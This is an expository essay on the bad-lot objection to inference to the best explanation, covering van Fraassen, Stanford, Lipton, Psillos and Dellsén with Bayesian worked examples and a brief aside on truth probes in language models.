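# Unconceived alternatives and the bad-lot objection to inferring the best available hypothesis

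## What it means to infer the best available hypothesis

Inference to the best explanation means concluding that a hypothesis is true because it explains the evidence better than its available rivals. Suppose a woman comes home to a broken lock, overturned furniture and missing valuables, and concludes that a burglar has been in her flat. She did not see a burglar, but she compared the explanations she could think of. A burglary would account for everything she found, while it seemed far-fetched to her that her flatmate had staged the scene to cheat an insurer. People reason this way constantly, often without noticing. Physicians do it when they settle on the illness that would best account for a patient's symptoms.

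Two philosophers have given reasons to distrust the last step, from "best" to "true". Bas van Fraassen objected in 1989 that a hypothesis can beat every rival under consideration and still be false, because the true hypothesis may not be among them. Believing the best one therefore requires a further reason to think that the true one has been considered, and van Fraassen doubted that people generally have such a reason. Kyle Stanford argued, in 2001 and at greater length in 2006, that scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory when another that nobody had yet thought of fitted their evidence about as well. He inferred that today's theories probably have such rivals too.

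The candidate set consists of the hypotheses that someone actually compares when choosing. A bad lot is a candidate set that does not contain the truth. The woman has a bad lot if police officers with a warrant for the wrong address forced her door, searched the rooms and took her jewellery as evidence, and she never thought of the police. An unconceived alternative, which is rarer, is a rival that the evidence supports about as well as the accepted theory and that nobody at the time had thought of. The police search does not qualify, since a neighbour might quickly suggest it.

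### Generating, ranking, concluding

Gilbert Harman named the inference and gave its first standard statement in 1965. In the passage quoted in Elliott's *Inference to the Best Explanation and the New Size Elitism*, the premise is that a hypothesis would explain the evidence better "than would any other hypothesis", and the conclusion is that it is true. Taken literally, the premise covers hypotheses that no one has formulated. Dellsén points out in *Explanatory Consolidation* that a reasoner normally can't know anything so sweeping, so he takes Harman to mean any other hypothesis that somebody has formulated. The textbook rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), which is another name for the same inference, includes this restriction: given some evidence and a list of candidate explanations, infer the truth of the candidate that explains the evidence best. Both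 van Fraassen's objection and Kyle Stanford's start from that restriction.

Peter Lipton, who wrote the best-known book on the subject, described the inference as having two stages, generating candidate hypotheses and selecting among them. It is useful to divide selection into ranking the candidates and concluding that the top one is true, because these steps can go wrong separately.

Generating hypotheses gets the least attention of the three. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, describes a man who wakes to a filthy kitchen in a flat he shares with two roommates. He immediately blames the one he is on bad terms with. In his anger he doesn't think of the other, although on calm reflection he would have found both equally likely to be responsible. His hypothesis is plausible enough, and he has considered no competitor, so the rule permits the inference. Ranking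 more carefully would not have helped him, because he had only one hypothesis to rank.

Ranking hypotheses relies on what philosophers call explanatory or theoretical virtues. Harman favoured the hypothesis that explains more and is simpler, more plausible and less ad hoc. A hypothesis is ad hoc to the extent that someone has adjusted it to fit evidence that would otherwise count against it. Elliott's example is Uri Geller, an illusionist who claimed paranormal powers. In 1973 he failed to show any on American television after a sceptical magician had given instructions for preparing the props, and he explained that he was having an off night.

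None of these virtues has an agreed analysis, and people do not always weigh them well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo in which participants, in some situations, grossly overrated the probability of simple explanations. Elliott raises the more basic difficulty that the virtues do not measure how well a hypothesis would explain the evidence if it were true. If Geller had powers and was having an off night, the off night would explain his failure perfectly well, but the story is too convenient to believe. She concludes that where the two standards conflict, the virtues are the better guide. The staged burglary supports her view, since it would account for every detail in the flat and is still less likely to be true. But "best" cannot simply mean "most probable" either, because, as Lipton saw, a rule to infer the most probable explanation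 does not help people find out which one that is.

The last step of the inference goes from the premise that one hypothesis ranks above the others on the list to the conclusion that it is true. Some philosophers weaken the conclusion to "probably true" or "approximately true", but even these go beyond a comparison with the others on the list.

Even without that mismatch, the inference would be fallible. Unlike the premises of a valid deduction, its premises do not guarantee its conclusion, and further information can undo it. If two friends fall out badly and someone then sees them jogging together, the natural conclusion is that they have made up, but that conclusion is no longer natural once one learns that they are former business partners who still have money matters to settle.

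The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes two similar puzzles in which astronomers inferred the best available hypothesis, with opposite results. Uranus departed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Newton could have been wrong, but John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier independently chose to give up the assumption that there were only seven planets, and their calculations led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also departed from the prediction, astronomers again postulated an unseen planet, Vulcan, but it does not exist. They reasoned no less carefully about Mercury than about Uranus, but the explanation that eventually worked, Einstein's general relativity, was not among anyone's candidates when the search for Vulcan began.

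### Underdetermination, elimination and realism

Underdetermination occurs when the evidence does not settle which of several rival hypotheses is true. The usual illustration is a shopper who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. This information rules out six oranges, but if the shopper bought at least one of each fruit, four combinations still fit, from one orange and eight apples to four oranges and two apples. Learning that the bag holds seven pieces of fruit would settle the matter, because the shopper must then have bought three oranges and four apples.

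Evidence cannot settle every choice between hypotheses. Newton's physics makes the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or drifting at a constant speed, so no observation could decide between the two. Philosophers have devoted much effort to permanent cases like this, but Stanford's argument needs only temporary ones, provided that they keep recurring. It requires that whenever scientists have to decide whether to believe a theory, some rival they have not thought of fits the available evidence about as well. John Stuart Mill had the same worry in the nineteenth century. He observed that two conflicting hypotheses can both account for all the known phenomena, and that there are probably a thousand more that "our minds are unfitted to conceive".

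Eliminative inference, which means accepting the hypothesis that remains after excluding its rivals, seems to avoid this problem. Harman relied on it too. In the extract on The Information Philosopher's *Inference to the Best Explanation*, he writes that one must be able to reject all the alternative hypotheses before the inference is warranted. Elimination is as safe as any deduction if the list of hypotheses is complete and every exclusion is sound, but both conditions are hard to meet outside mathematics.

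The French physicist Pierre Duhem made the point with an experiment on light. One theory held that light is a stream of fast particles, and the other that it is a wave in a medium. The particle theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the reverse. Léon Foucault's experiment confirmed the wave theory's prediction, but Duhem denied that this settled the matter, for two reasons. First, the failed prediction depended on many other assumptions besides the particle hypothesis, so the mistake might lie in one of those. Second, even if the particle theory was false, it did not follow that the wave theory was true. Two contradictory theorems of geometry leave no third option, but two hypotheses in physics do. Light may be projectiles or waves, Duhem wrote, but "is it forbidden to be anything else at all?" Physicists later adopted another theory, the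 quantum theory of light.

These questions matter to philosophers of science largely because of scientific realism, the view that our best theories are at least approximately true, including their claims about things nobody can observe. Many realists also hold that science converges on a true account, a tenet that appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism*. The evidence for unobservable things is often that they would explain what we observe. Early defenders of the germ theory of disease had no experimental method that could directly establish that germs exist, so, as Dellsén describes, they argued that germs would explain a great range of observable things, including fermentation and the spread of cholera. Giving up inference to the best explanation therefore means giving up much of the case for realism. Van Fraassen accepted that consequence.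 On his view, science aims at theories that are right about everything observable, and a scientist can make full use of a theory without believing what it says about unobservable things.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Probability offers a more exact way to do the ranking. The prior probability of a hypothesis is how probable it is before the new evidence comes in. Its likelihood is the probability of the evidence on the supposition that the hypothesis is true. The posterior probability is how probable the hypothesis is once one has taken the evidence into account, and Bayesian updating means moving from prior to posterior by Bayes' rule:

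posterior of H = (prior of H × likelihood of H) ÷ (the sum of prior × likelihood over all the hypotheses)

In the broken lock example, suppose that on a given day burglars break into 20 of 100,000 homes, and half of those burglaries leave a scene like the one in the flat. Suppose also that a resident stages a burglary in one home, and that staged burglaries always look like this because they are meant to. Then 10 homes show the scene because of burglars and 1 because of staging. If nothing else produces such a scene, the posterior probability of burglary is 10 ÷ 11, or about 91 per cent. Staging has the higher likelihood, 100 per cent against 50, but a lower posterior probability because its prior is a twentieth as large.

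If the police search 4 of the 100,000 homes that day and leave half of them in this state, that adds 2 homes.

| Hypothesis | Homes per 100,000 (prior) | Share that show the scene (likelihood) | Homes that show the scene | Posterior without the police on the list | Posterior with the police on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 20 | 50% | 10 | 91% | 77% |
| Staged by a resident | 1 | 100% | 1 | 9% | 8% |
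| Police search | 4 | 50% | 2 | – | 15% |

The probability of burglary has dropped from 91 to 77 per cent, although nothing in the flat has changed. Burglary is ten times as probable as staging in both columns. Omitting a hypothesis from the list doesn't change the relative probabilities of the others, but it distorts their absolute probabilities, which the concluding step depends on.

Bayes' rule does not supply the priors and likelihoods used in it, and it has no term for explanatory quality. Lipton proposed that inference to the best explanation complements Bayesian reasoning because explanatory considerations guide the choice of priors and, where necessary, likelihoods. Others, including Harman, regard inference to the best explanation as a basic form of reasoning that does not reduce to any other.

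### Activations, features and probes

The same pattern of inference appears in research on language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. As such a network processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. The activations encode properties of the text, called features, such as whether it is in French. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a property off the activations, but they ordinarily need labelled examples. To build a probe for truth, they would collect statements, ask people to mark each one true or false, and train the probe to distinguish the two groups. This works for capital cities and simple sums but fails where people cannot check the answers, as with a very long proof. In those cases researchers would most like to know whether the model's output agrees with what it internally represents as true,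 which is roughly what they mean by its beliefs. They are therefore interested in label-free methods, which assign truth values or quality labels without correct answers provided by humans. Some of these methods search the activations for the feature that best satisfies the consistency rules of truth, such as the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. A researcher who calls that feature the model's belief has generated candidates, ranked them and concluded that the top-ranked one is correct.

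## The missing premise between "best" and "true"

Adding the police to the list lowered the probability of burglary from 91 to 77 per cent, and no comparison of burglary with staging could have revealed this. In *Laws and Symmetry*, van Fraassen (1989) built a general objection on this limitation. He argued against the idea of a rule that takes people from the evidence alone to warranted new beliefs. He argued that inference to the best explanation cannot be such a rule, because those who follow it must already hold a belief that neither the evidence nor the ranking gives them.

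### What the ranking leaves out

The argument runs as follows.

1. People can rank only the hypotheses that someone has proposed.
2. To believe a hypothesis is, at the least, to consider it more likely to be true than not.
3. The winner cannot be more likely to be true than the candidate set is to contain the truth.
4. Whoever believes the winner must therefore already consider it more likely than not that the set contains the truth.

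Van Fraassen leaves implicit that the winner can be no more likely to be true than the set is to contain the truth. This is hard to dispute, since the set contains the truth whenever the winner is true. It is also close to a truism that people can rank only hypotheses someone has proposed, and "more likely than not" is a low bar for belief. A defender of the rule therefore has to explain where the prior belief that the set probably contains the truth comes from. A better ranking method would not help, because the argument is the same whether people rank by simplicity, scope or Bayes' rule.

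Suppose a doctor is considering three diagnoses. If one of them is right, their probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and she puts the chance that one of them is right at 0.6. The leading diagnosis then has a probability of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, the others have 0.12 and 0.06, and the remaining 0.40 is the chance that she has not listed the right illness. The leading diagnosis is three and a half times as probable as the runner-up, but it is probably wrong. Its probability exceeds 0.5 only when the chance that the list contains the right diagnosis exceeds 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.71. The burglary calculation has the same structure. The woman's two hypotheses accounted for 11 of the 13 homes that showed the scene, and 10/11 × 11/13 gives the 77 per cent.

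The doctor's figure of 0.6 satisfies van Fraassen's condition, since she thinks the truth is more likely than not to be on her list. His condition is therefore necessary for believing the winner but not sufficient. How much more confident she must be that the list contains the truth depends on how far the winner is ahead of the other hypotheses on it.

| Probability of the winner if the set contains the truth | Chance that the set contains the truth must exceed |
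|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.56 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 or less | no chance is high enough |

Van Fraassen's example for the bottom row is a horse race. Someone thinks that one of the first six horses will probably win and that No. 1 is the best of the six, but she may still be unwilling to predict that No. 1 will win. If she gives the six a joint chance of 0.9 and No. 1 a third of it, No. 1 has a probability of 0.3. She turns away, then hears a great cheer at the finish. The best explanation she can think of is that No. 1 has won, but she is no readier to say so than before. She is right not to apply the rule, even though her candidate set is probably a good one.

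In 1980 van Fraassen described someone who hears scratching in the wall and the patter of little feet, finds that the cheese has disappeared, and concludes that a mouse has moved in. In *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, Dellsén retells the story with a bad lot. The listener never thinks of a mouse and considers only three explanations: someone is playing an elaborate prank, she is hallucinating and losing her memory at the same time, or the cheese has come to life and is roaming the walls. Both premises of the inference to the prank are true, because the noises are real and the prank explains them better than the other two stories do, but the conclusion is still very improbable.

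The inference in the cheese story is weaker than ordinary inductive reasoning, which can also lead from true premises to a false conclusion. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 96 per cent of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French, and Louise is one of them. She may not speak both, but the premises make it probable that she does. In the cheese story, true premises do not even make the conclusion probable. Dellsén adds that the same problem affects justification. The listener can be fully justified in believing that she heard the noises, and that the prank is the best of the explanations she has considered, without being at all justified in believing that the prank happened. Jonah Schupbach denies that this is a fault in the form of inference, and Peter Lipton argues that people who rank hypotheses reliably must also be good at finding true ones. The next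 section examines both defences.

Van Fraassen claimed only that the winner "may well be the best of a bad lot", not that candidate sets usually lack the truth. In 1996 Stathis Psillos, a defender of scientific realism, read him as claiming that the truth is more likely to lie among hypotheses nobody has thought of, and complained that he was asking scientists to exclude every possibility of error. Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, including van Fraassen himself, rejected this reading in *A Defence of Van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (1997). They replied that he need not show that the truth is probably outside the set, because defenders of the rule must give a reason for thinking that it is inside.

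Often there is such a reason. People have long experience of what makes cheese disappear from kitchens, and the usual causes are few. Ladyman and colleagues also point out that someone who infers a mouse already believes that mice exist, whereas a scientist who infers a new kind of unobservable thing has no such prior belief. In his work on the electron, for example, J. J. Thomson found that cathode rays carried negative charge and responded to electric and magnetic forces as negatively charged particles would. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that he could see "no escape from the conclusion" that they were such particles. Read literally, this is a report of which explanations he could think of. It supports the conclusion only if he would probably have thought of any other good explanation that existed.

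The objection does not imply that Thomson was irrational. Van Fraassen says that people are not irrational merely for coming to believe something because it explained the facts. On his view, they become irrational when they adopt this as a rule, and even more so when they think the rule obliges everyone else to agree. Giving up such a rule is a larger concession for realists than it may seem in ordinary life, because they often argue that one *ought* to believe well-confirmed theories about unobservable things, and for that they need a rule that binds other people.

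### Privilege, force majeure and retrenchment

Van Fraassen anticipated three replies. The first, which he calls privilege, is that human beings are naturally good at thinking of the right range of hypotheses. The second, force majeure, is that people have to choose from the hypotheses they have. The third, retrenchment, is to offer a more modest rule under the old name.

Privilege would supply the missing premise directly, if anyone could justify it. One possible justification is evolutionary, since our ancestors survived by getting things right. Van Fraassen answers that natural selection rewards past success, while privilege concerns the future success of new theories. He gives the example of moths in industrial England, which became dark because predators caught the light ones, not because moths had begun to produce more dark offspring in anticipation of the soot. Alvin Plantinga suggested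 a religious justification, that people made in God's image could expect their guesses at explanation to be well adapted to the truth. Van Fraassen replies that a creator might have equipped us to see the truth about what matters to him, such as the difference between love and lust, but not about quarks. He concludes that privilege is consistent but unsupported.

His reply to the evolutionary argument is weaker for everyday matters than for physics. Selection plausibly favoured animals that could guess what was rustling in the grass, and the environment has not changed enough to make that ability useless. It is much less plausible that selection favoured good guesses about the structure of atoms.

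Psillos accepted that scientists need privilege, but he thought it came from what they already know. Ladyman and colleagues report his argument that accepted theories drastically reduce the number of hypotheses that could be true. This fairly describes how scientists work, but whether the reduction helps depends on whether the accepted theories are true. Newton's theory led astronomers to Neptune, but it also led them to posit Vulcan, a planet that does not exist.

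Psillos admitted that the appeal seems to beg the question, but he thought it legitimate against van Fraassen. Van Fraassen calls a theory "empirically adequate" if it is right about everything observable, and Psillos asked how he can know that the empirically adequate theory is on the list. Ladyman and colleagues objected to the assumption that there is only one such theory. If every theory has indefinitely many rivals that agree with it about everything observable, then an empiricist needs the list to include only one of the many empirically adequate theories, whereas a realist needs it to include the true one. They also argued that an empiricist could rely on background theories being empirically adequate, without supposing them true. These points show that an empiricist can assume less than a realist, but they do not show that an empiricist needs no assumption at all. Even if van Fraassen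 faces the same difficulty, that does not repair the rule.

*Scientific Realism* (Lyons 2025) presents the no-miracles argument as the realist's justification for privilege. The argument is that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Richard Boyd developed a detailed version in the 1980s, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. Scientists rely on accepted theories when they design experiments, for example to decide which disturbances to shield against, and their methods keep producing accurate new theories. Boyd argues that the best explanation is that the accepted theories are approximately true. Since scientists mostly arrived at those theories by inference to the best explanation, he concludes that this form of inference must be reliable.

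Critics reply that Boyd uses the very inference he is defending. Psillos considers this harmless, because using a rule to assess itself does not guarantee a favourable verdict. The encyclopedia gives the counterexample of a community that always infers the *worst* explanation. Its theories fail constantly, and the worst possible explanation of this failure is that its rule is reliable, so the community concludes by its own rule that the rule is reliable. Psillos would exclude this case, because he also requires that there be no reason to distrust the rule. But van Fraassen has offered a reason to distrust inference to the best explanation, so Boyd's argument can reassure people who already trust the inference without giving anyone else a reason to trust it. Boyd's conclusion is also only the best explanation of scientific success that philosophers have considered, so the true explanation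 may again be missing from the list.

Pleading force majeure shifts the question from what to believe to what to do. Van Fraassen takes an example from William James in which a walker in the mountains must jump a crevasse or spend the night in the cold, and either a fall or the cold would almost certainly kill her. If she jumps, an onlooker cannot infer that she expected to get across, because even a small chance was worth taking. Similarly, if a princess has to open one of ten doors and tigers wait behind nine, her choice shows only that she gave that door at least a one-in-ten chance of being the safe one. If there may be tigers behind all ten, she may have given it a lower chance than that.

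Scientists are in a similar position when they stake their careers on a theory. Van Fraassen asks whether a scientist would consider his life wasted if the theory turned out to be false. If so, the scientist would have to say that Descartes and Newton wasted their lives too. If he would be content to have found the limits of a theory, or a phenomenon that every later theory must account for, then working on a theory does not commit him to believing it. This seems right about research, but it is less helpful when someone has to rely on the theory being true. A doctor considering a dangerous drug for the illness she has diagnosed also has to act, but whether she prescribes the drug or orders another test can depend on how probable the diagnosis is.

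Those who retrench say the rule was only ever meant to have people take explanatory quality into account when they assign probabilities, not to have them believe the best explanation outright. One defense of this view is that the features that make a theory explanatory also make it more likely to be true. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart argued this for simplicity. He gave some prior probability to the universe's being simple, and held that, if it is, a simple explanation of the phenomena is more probable than the hypothesis that the explanation is false but the phenomena are the same.

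Van Fraassen suspects an equivocation on "simple", which could mean that the universe has a simple structure or that creatures like us can describe it. Our successes in describing it are poor evidence of the second, because they all come from the parts our abilities let us describe. A frog that notices only moving things could catch flies well without knowing how many motionless animals were nearby. Structural simplicity doesn't help much either, since a part of a simple whole can be complicated. "All living descendants of Geoffrey of Monmouth" picks out a set of people in a few words, but it would be hopeless to pick out the same people by their addresses and blood types without mentioning the past.

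The other fallback is to change how people respond to new evidence, by giving the hypothesis that best explains it more probability than Bayes' rule allows. Van Fraassen objected that anyone who does this will accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. Suppose a woman thinks some piece of evidence has an even chance of turning up. If it does, Bayes' rule would give a hypothesis a probability of 70 per cent, but she plans to raise this to 80 because the hypothesis explains the evidence so well. Today she considers £70 a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if the hypothesis is true, with a refund if the evidence does not turn up. A bookmaker buys one from her. If the evidence turns up, he sells her an identical ticket for £80, which she now considers fair, so the tickets cancel out and she is £10 down. He also makes an even £5 bet with her that the evidence will not turn up.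 She ends up £5 down either way, because if the evidence turns up she wins £5 against her £10 loss, and if it does not, she refunds the ticket and loses the £5 bet.

*Abductive Reasoning in Science* (Dellsén 2024) describes Igor Douven's reply that this vulnerability may be worth accepting. In computer simulations, agents estimating a coin's bias from repeated tosses became confident of the truth faster if they used a bonus, although they also became confident of falsehoods more often. Even if Douven is right, the bonus does not remove the original difficulty, because it belongs to the hypothesis that in fact explains the evidence best and, as Dellsén points out, nobody can award it until someone has formulated that hypothesis.

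### A random member of a mostly false class

Van Fraassen also offered a more aggressive argument against the claim that explanatory theories are likely to be true. Many theories, perhaps never formulated, agree with all the evidence so far and explain it at least as well as our best theory does. They contradict one another on matters beyond the evidence, so most of them are false. The only thing we know about our best theory that bears on its truth is that it belongs to this class. We should therefore treat it as a random member of the class and conclude that it is very probably false.

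The bad-lot objection is a demand for a reason to believe the winning theory, whereas this argument is meant to give a reason to disbelieve it. If a theory had nine equally good rivals, its probability would be at most one in ten. With even one such rival, it would be at most one half, which is already too low for belief.

Van Fraassen accepts the objection that his class is too large, because he could pad it with theories that share one disagreement with ours and differ from one another on questions ours does not cover. He therefore counts only one theory for each way of disagreeing with ours. Most of the class is still false, he says, since at most one way of settling each question is right. He regards any claim to know more in our theory's favour than how well it explains as privilege again. The philosopher David Armstrong thought that van Fraassen must be "having a bit of fun". Van Fraassen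 said he thought he knew what was wrong with the argument, but that his diagnosis belonged to a different theory of knowledge, in which rules like inference to the best explanation have no standing. He maintained that those who accept the rule have no answer to the argument.

Psillos denied that anyone had shown the class of rival explanations to be large. He wrote that one would first have to show that there always are other potential explanations, and then that they explain the evidence equally well. Ladyman and colleagues conceded that van Fraassen "overplays his hand" here and had not argued for the claim, so they tried to do without it. They pointed out that even if no unlisted hypothesis beats the best one on the list, there may be a tie for first place, in which case the rule does not select anything. They also made the bolder claim that the mere possibility of equally good rivals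 makes the step from the evidence to the theory unwarranted.

That last claim is too strong. Suppose, generously, that a theory is certain to be true if it has no equally good rival, and has a one in ten chance of being true if it has nine. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the nine rivals exist, the theory's probability is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91. It falls below one half only when the chance that they exist exceeds about 56 per cent. The argument therefore works only if equally good rivals probably exist, which is why the historical evidence discussed later matters.

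Ladyman and colleagues did have an actual case. Bohm's mechanics, in which particles always have definite positions, makes the same predictions as elementary quantum mechanics. They acknowledged that some realists consider physics exceptional in this respect, and that one cannot simply generalise from it to the other sciences. The example also falls short because the random-member argument is about theories that explain equally well, and two theories can make the same predictions without explaining equally well. A standard example is special relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's older theory of the ether, a medium supposed to fill space. Their predictions agree, but most philosophers of science consider relativity the better explanation, usually because it does not need the ether.

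The assumption of indifference is also doubtful, because the result depends on how one counts the alternatives. Suppose a theory says a force weakens with the square of the distance. If the alternative is "some other power", indifference gives the theory a probability of one half. If the alternatives are "a lower power" and "a higher power", it gives one third, and a finer division gives less, although nobody has learned anything about the force. The instruction to admit one theory for each way of disagreeing does not settle how finely to divide those ways. Van Fraassen knew of such problems, and a later chapter of *Laws and Symmetry* is about the paradoxes that arise when people assign probabilities by indifference.

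A more modest argument survives this criticism. To consider a theory more likely true than not, one must give it a higher probability than all its equally good rivals put together. Explanatory quality cannot justify the difference, since the theories are assumed to be equally good explanations. Nor can the fact that somebody thought of this theory first, unless scientists are privileged. So if there are such rivals, a realist needs some other reason for favouring the theory, although this argument does not show that the theory is probably false.

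Psillos also objected that the argument would be just as damaging to van Fraassen's own position. If our best theory is a random member of a class of theories that fit the data, why should anyone expect it to be right even about what we will observe? Ladyman and colleagues answered that if a theory is empirically adequate, rivals that fit the data equally well are empirically adequate too. This answer works only if "the data" include everything that anyone could ever observe. But van Fraassen defined his class by the evidence so far, and theories that agree on that evidence can make different predictions. Taken at face value, his argument would therefore make ordinary predictions as doubtful as claims about electrons.

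In a paper written with Ladyman and two others, van Fraassen is said to have given up the idea that beliefs have an ultimate justification, and to accept the scepticism that follows from rejecting inference to the best explanation altogether. He does not doubt that people can see the truth about trees, animals and one another in immediate experience. He also holds that it is rational to believe anything one is not rationally compelled to disbelieve, so people may go on expecting the sun to rise without a rule that obliges them to. His three co-authors thought that leaving common-sense beliefs about objects without any justification might be a serious problem for his view.

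## Attempts to show that the premise comes for free

People who want to keep inference to the best explanation unchanged have to say why the truth is probably among the candidates. Van Fraassen had dismissed privilege, a natural talent for thinking of the right hypotheses, as unsupported. Peter Lipton and Jonah Schupbach tried to remove the burden. Lipton argued that anyone who accepts that scientists rank theories reliably must also accept that they tend to think of true ones. Schupbach argued that a form of inference need not supply such a premise. Neither shows that the best available hypothesis is probably true, although one of Lipton's arguments does establish what a realist has to claim.

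Lipton's *Is the Best Good Enough?* (1993) calls the objection the argument from underconsideration and gives it two premises. The first is that scientists can reliably rank the theories they have thought of, but cannot tell from the ranking how probable the top theory is. The second is that they have no reason to think their way of generating theories makes it likely that a true one is among them.

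Lipton thought that flatly denying either premise would lead to a standoff. If scientists rank theories reliably, each new theory is more likely to be true than the one it replaces, but he did not think this was enough. Scientists need to know how probable their best theory is when deciding whether to develop it or look for a better one. He therefore tried to show that people who can make comparative judgements can also make absolute ones.

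### A theory against its own negation

Lipton pointed out that scientists can know the truth is among the theories they consider, even though they cannot think of every possible theory. Exactly one of a theory and its negation is true, so a list of just those two always contains the truth. If scientists rank reliably and they rank the theory above its negation, the theory is probably true. They do seem to make such comparisons, for example when they ask whether some entity exists or whether one thing causes another.

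Dellsén replies that a bare negation usually explains nothing. In the broken lock case, the negation is that no burglar broke in, stole things and made a mess. This rules out one explanation and offers no other, so if the woman ranks by explanatory quality, burglary automatically ranks above it. The same is true of any other hypothesis that would explain the scene. Staging ranks above "nobody staged it", so she would have to accept two rival explanations at once. She could make the negation more informative by listing the ways it might be true, but she would need to have thought of them already.

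Ranking the two by probability avoids this absurdity but does not help Lipton. The doctor in the earlier example gave her leading diagnosis a probability of 0.42, so its negation has a probability of 0.58 and ranks higher. She could work this out only because she had already assigned a probability of 0.40 to the right illness being missing from her list. To rank a theory against its negation, people need an opinion about the hypotheses they have not listed, and they cannot get that opinion from the ranking.

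Lipton expected sceptics to say that scientists can rank only contraries, which are hypotheses that cannot both be true but can both be false, such as a real burglary and a staged one. He answered that anyone who accepts that scientists can rank contraries must also accept that they can rank contradictories.

- Suppose that T2 is a contrary of T1 and ranks above it. T2 entails that T1 is false, so "not T1" also ranks above T1.
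- Suppose that T3 is a contrary of "not T1" and ranks above it. T3 entails T1, so T1 also ranks above "not T1".

The reasoning relies on the fact that a statement is at least as probable as anything that entails it. For example, T1 could be that there was a burglary, T2 that the burglary was staged, and T3 that there was a burglary at three in the afternoon, which entails T1.

Dellsén accepts the logic for the sake of argument but shows that it does not help anyone worried about a bad lot. He imagines a detective who fears that her chief suspect is only the best of a bad lot. To use T2, she has to find a more plausible suspect, but then she drops the original one and has the same worry about the replacement. T3 would give her what she wants, because it would rank the top hypothesis above its negation. But to use it she would have to compare "a burglar broke in at three o'clock" with "no burglar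 broke in", and if she could not compare burglary with its negation before, adding a time does not make the comparison easier.

Two defenders of the underconsideration argument, Wray (2008) in *The Argument from Underconsideration as Grounds for Anti‐realism* and Khalifa (2010) in *Default Privilege and Bad Lots*, had already replied to Lipton. Dellsén thinks both misread Lipton's construction. On his account, Khalifa argued that the construction makes scientists incoherent, because a theory that ranks below one contrary and above another would have to rank both below and above its own negation. But Lipton never said that a theory that ranks above a contrary also ranks above its negation. The doctor's leading diagnosis, for example, ranks above both listed rivals but below its negation.

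Wray took Lipton to rely on the fact that two contraries always disagree about some particular claim. He answered that scientists could then infer only this claim, and not that a theory is likely to be true "in all its details". Dellsén replies, correctly, that T1 can be as detailed as one likes. Still, Wray's point applies when people can rank contradictories. Dellsén allows that such cases may exist, though he could not think of a plausible one. A randomised trial may be an example. If doctors give a drug to half their patients, chosen at random, and the drug makes no difference, the two groups should recover at similar rates. A large gap counts heavily against "no difference", and the doctors do not need a list of the ways in which the drug might work. But they learn only that it makes some difference. Realists want to believe detailed theories about unobservable causes, and the trial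 does not identify one.

Lipton also anticipated a sceptic who lets scientists rank a theory against its negation but predicts that the negation will nearly always win. "All planets move in ellipses" is an interesting claim, while "some planets do not" is a dull one that could be true in countless ways. Lipton objected that this sceptic is only saying that scientists are unlikely to think of interesting truths. He added that scientists often rank interesting claims above their negations. If those rankings are reliable, scientists have found interesting truths, and if they are not, the sceptic has withdrawn the ability he first granted. But the sceptic never had to grant that scientists can rank a theory against its negation. He can grant only that they are good at ranking the theories they have thought of, just as a doctor can be excellent at weighing three diagnoses against one another and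 have no idea how many illnesses she has never heard of.

### Reliable ranking and true background theories

Lipton's other argument does not depend on negations. When scientists test a new theory, they rely on background theories, which are those they already accept. Background theories affect how scientists understand their instruments and describe their data, how plausible they find the new theory beforehand, and what they take the data to show about it. If most of the background were badly wrong, it would skew the ranking, and false theories would often come out ahead of true ones. Dellsén sets out the argument in these steps:

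1. Scientists rank theories reliably.
2. They could not do so unless their background theories were mostly true, at least approximately.
3. If their background theories are mostly true, scientists generally come up with approximately true theories, because they had to come up with the background theories too.
4. So scientists generally come up with approximately true theories.

If this is right, the two premises of the underconsideration argument contradict each other, since the reliable ranking the sceptic grants implies the privilege he denies. Lipton maintained that weakening the first premise would not save the argument, because even moderately reliable ranking requires moderate privilege. He asks readers to imagine two isolated scientific communities that have always been equally good at ranking. One happened to think of true theories in the past, and the other thought only of wildly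 false ones. Lipton thinks they are clearly not equally reliable at ranking new theories now, since the second judges everything against a false background.

Dellsén's main objection is that "reliable ranker" has two meanings, and the argument needs both. It can mean someone who generally ranks one theory above another when the evidence supports it better, or when it is closer to the truth. Continental drift shows the difference. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, but most geologists went on believing that they stay roughly where they are. Dellsén thinks the evidence at the time arguably favoured the geologists, partly because it indicated that continents could not move as fast as Wegener's theory sometimes required. The evidence came to favour a version of his theory, plate tectonics, only in the 1950s and 1960s, thanks in part to new technology for studying the oceans.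 If so, the geologists had ranked the theories as their evidence supported, but had put the one further from the truth first.

If reliable rankers are people who follow the evidence, van Fraassen can accept step 1, since he describes comparing theories as weighing them in the light of the evidence. But then step 2 is false, because people can weigh their evidence correctly against a false background. If reliable rankers are people who follow the truth, step 2 is plausible, but a sceptic has no reason to grant step 1. Wray had already argued similarly that the inconsistency Lipton alleges disappears once one understands what anti-realists mean when they call scientists reliable. The two communities also fit this diagnosis, since they weigh evidence equally well, and calling them equally reliable is clearly wrong only if reliability means following the truth.

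Dellsén goes too far when he rejects step 1 on the truth-following reading. He says that scientists would need direct access to how accurate theories are, but they could generally rank the more accurate theory higher just by following evidence that seldom misleads. Continental drift would then be an exception. This possibility does not save Lipton's argument, because the sceptic has not conceded it. The sceptic also doesn't have to say that evidence usually misleads, which would amount to the general scepticism about induction that Lipton wanted to keep out of the debate, because a false background theory may have been the best of an earlier bad lot.

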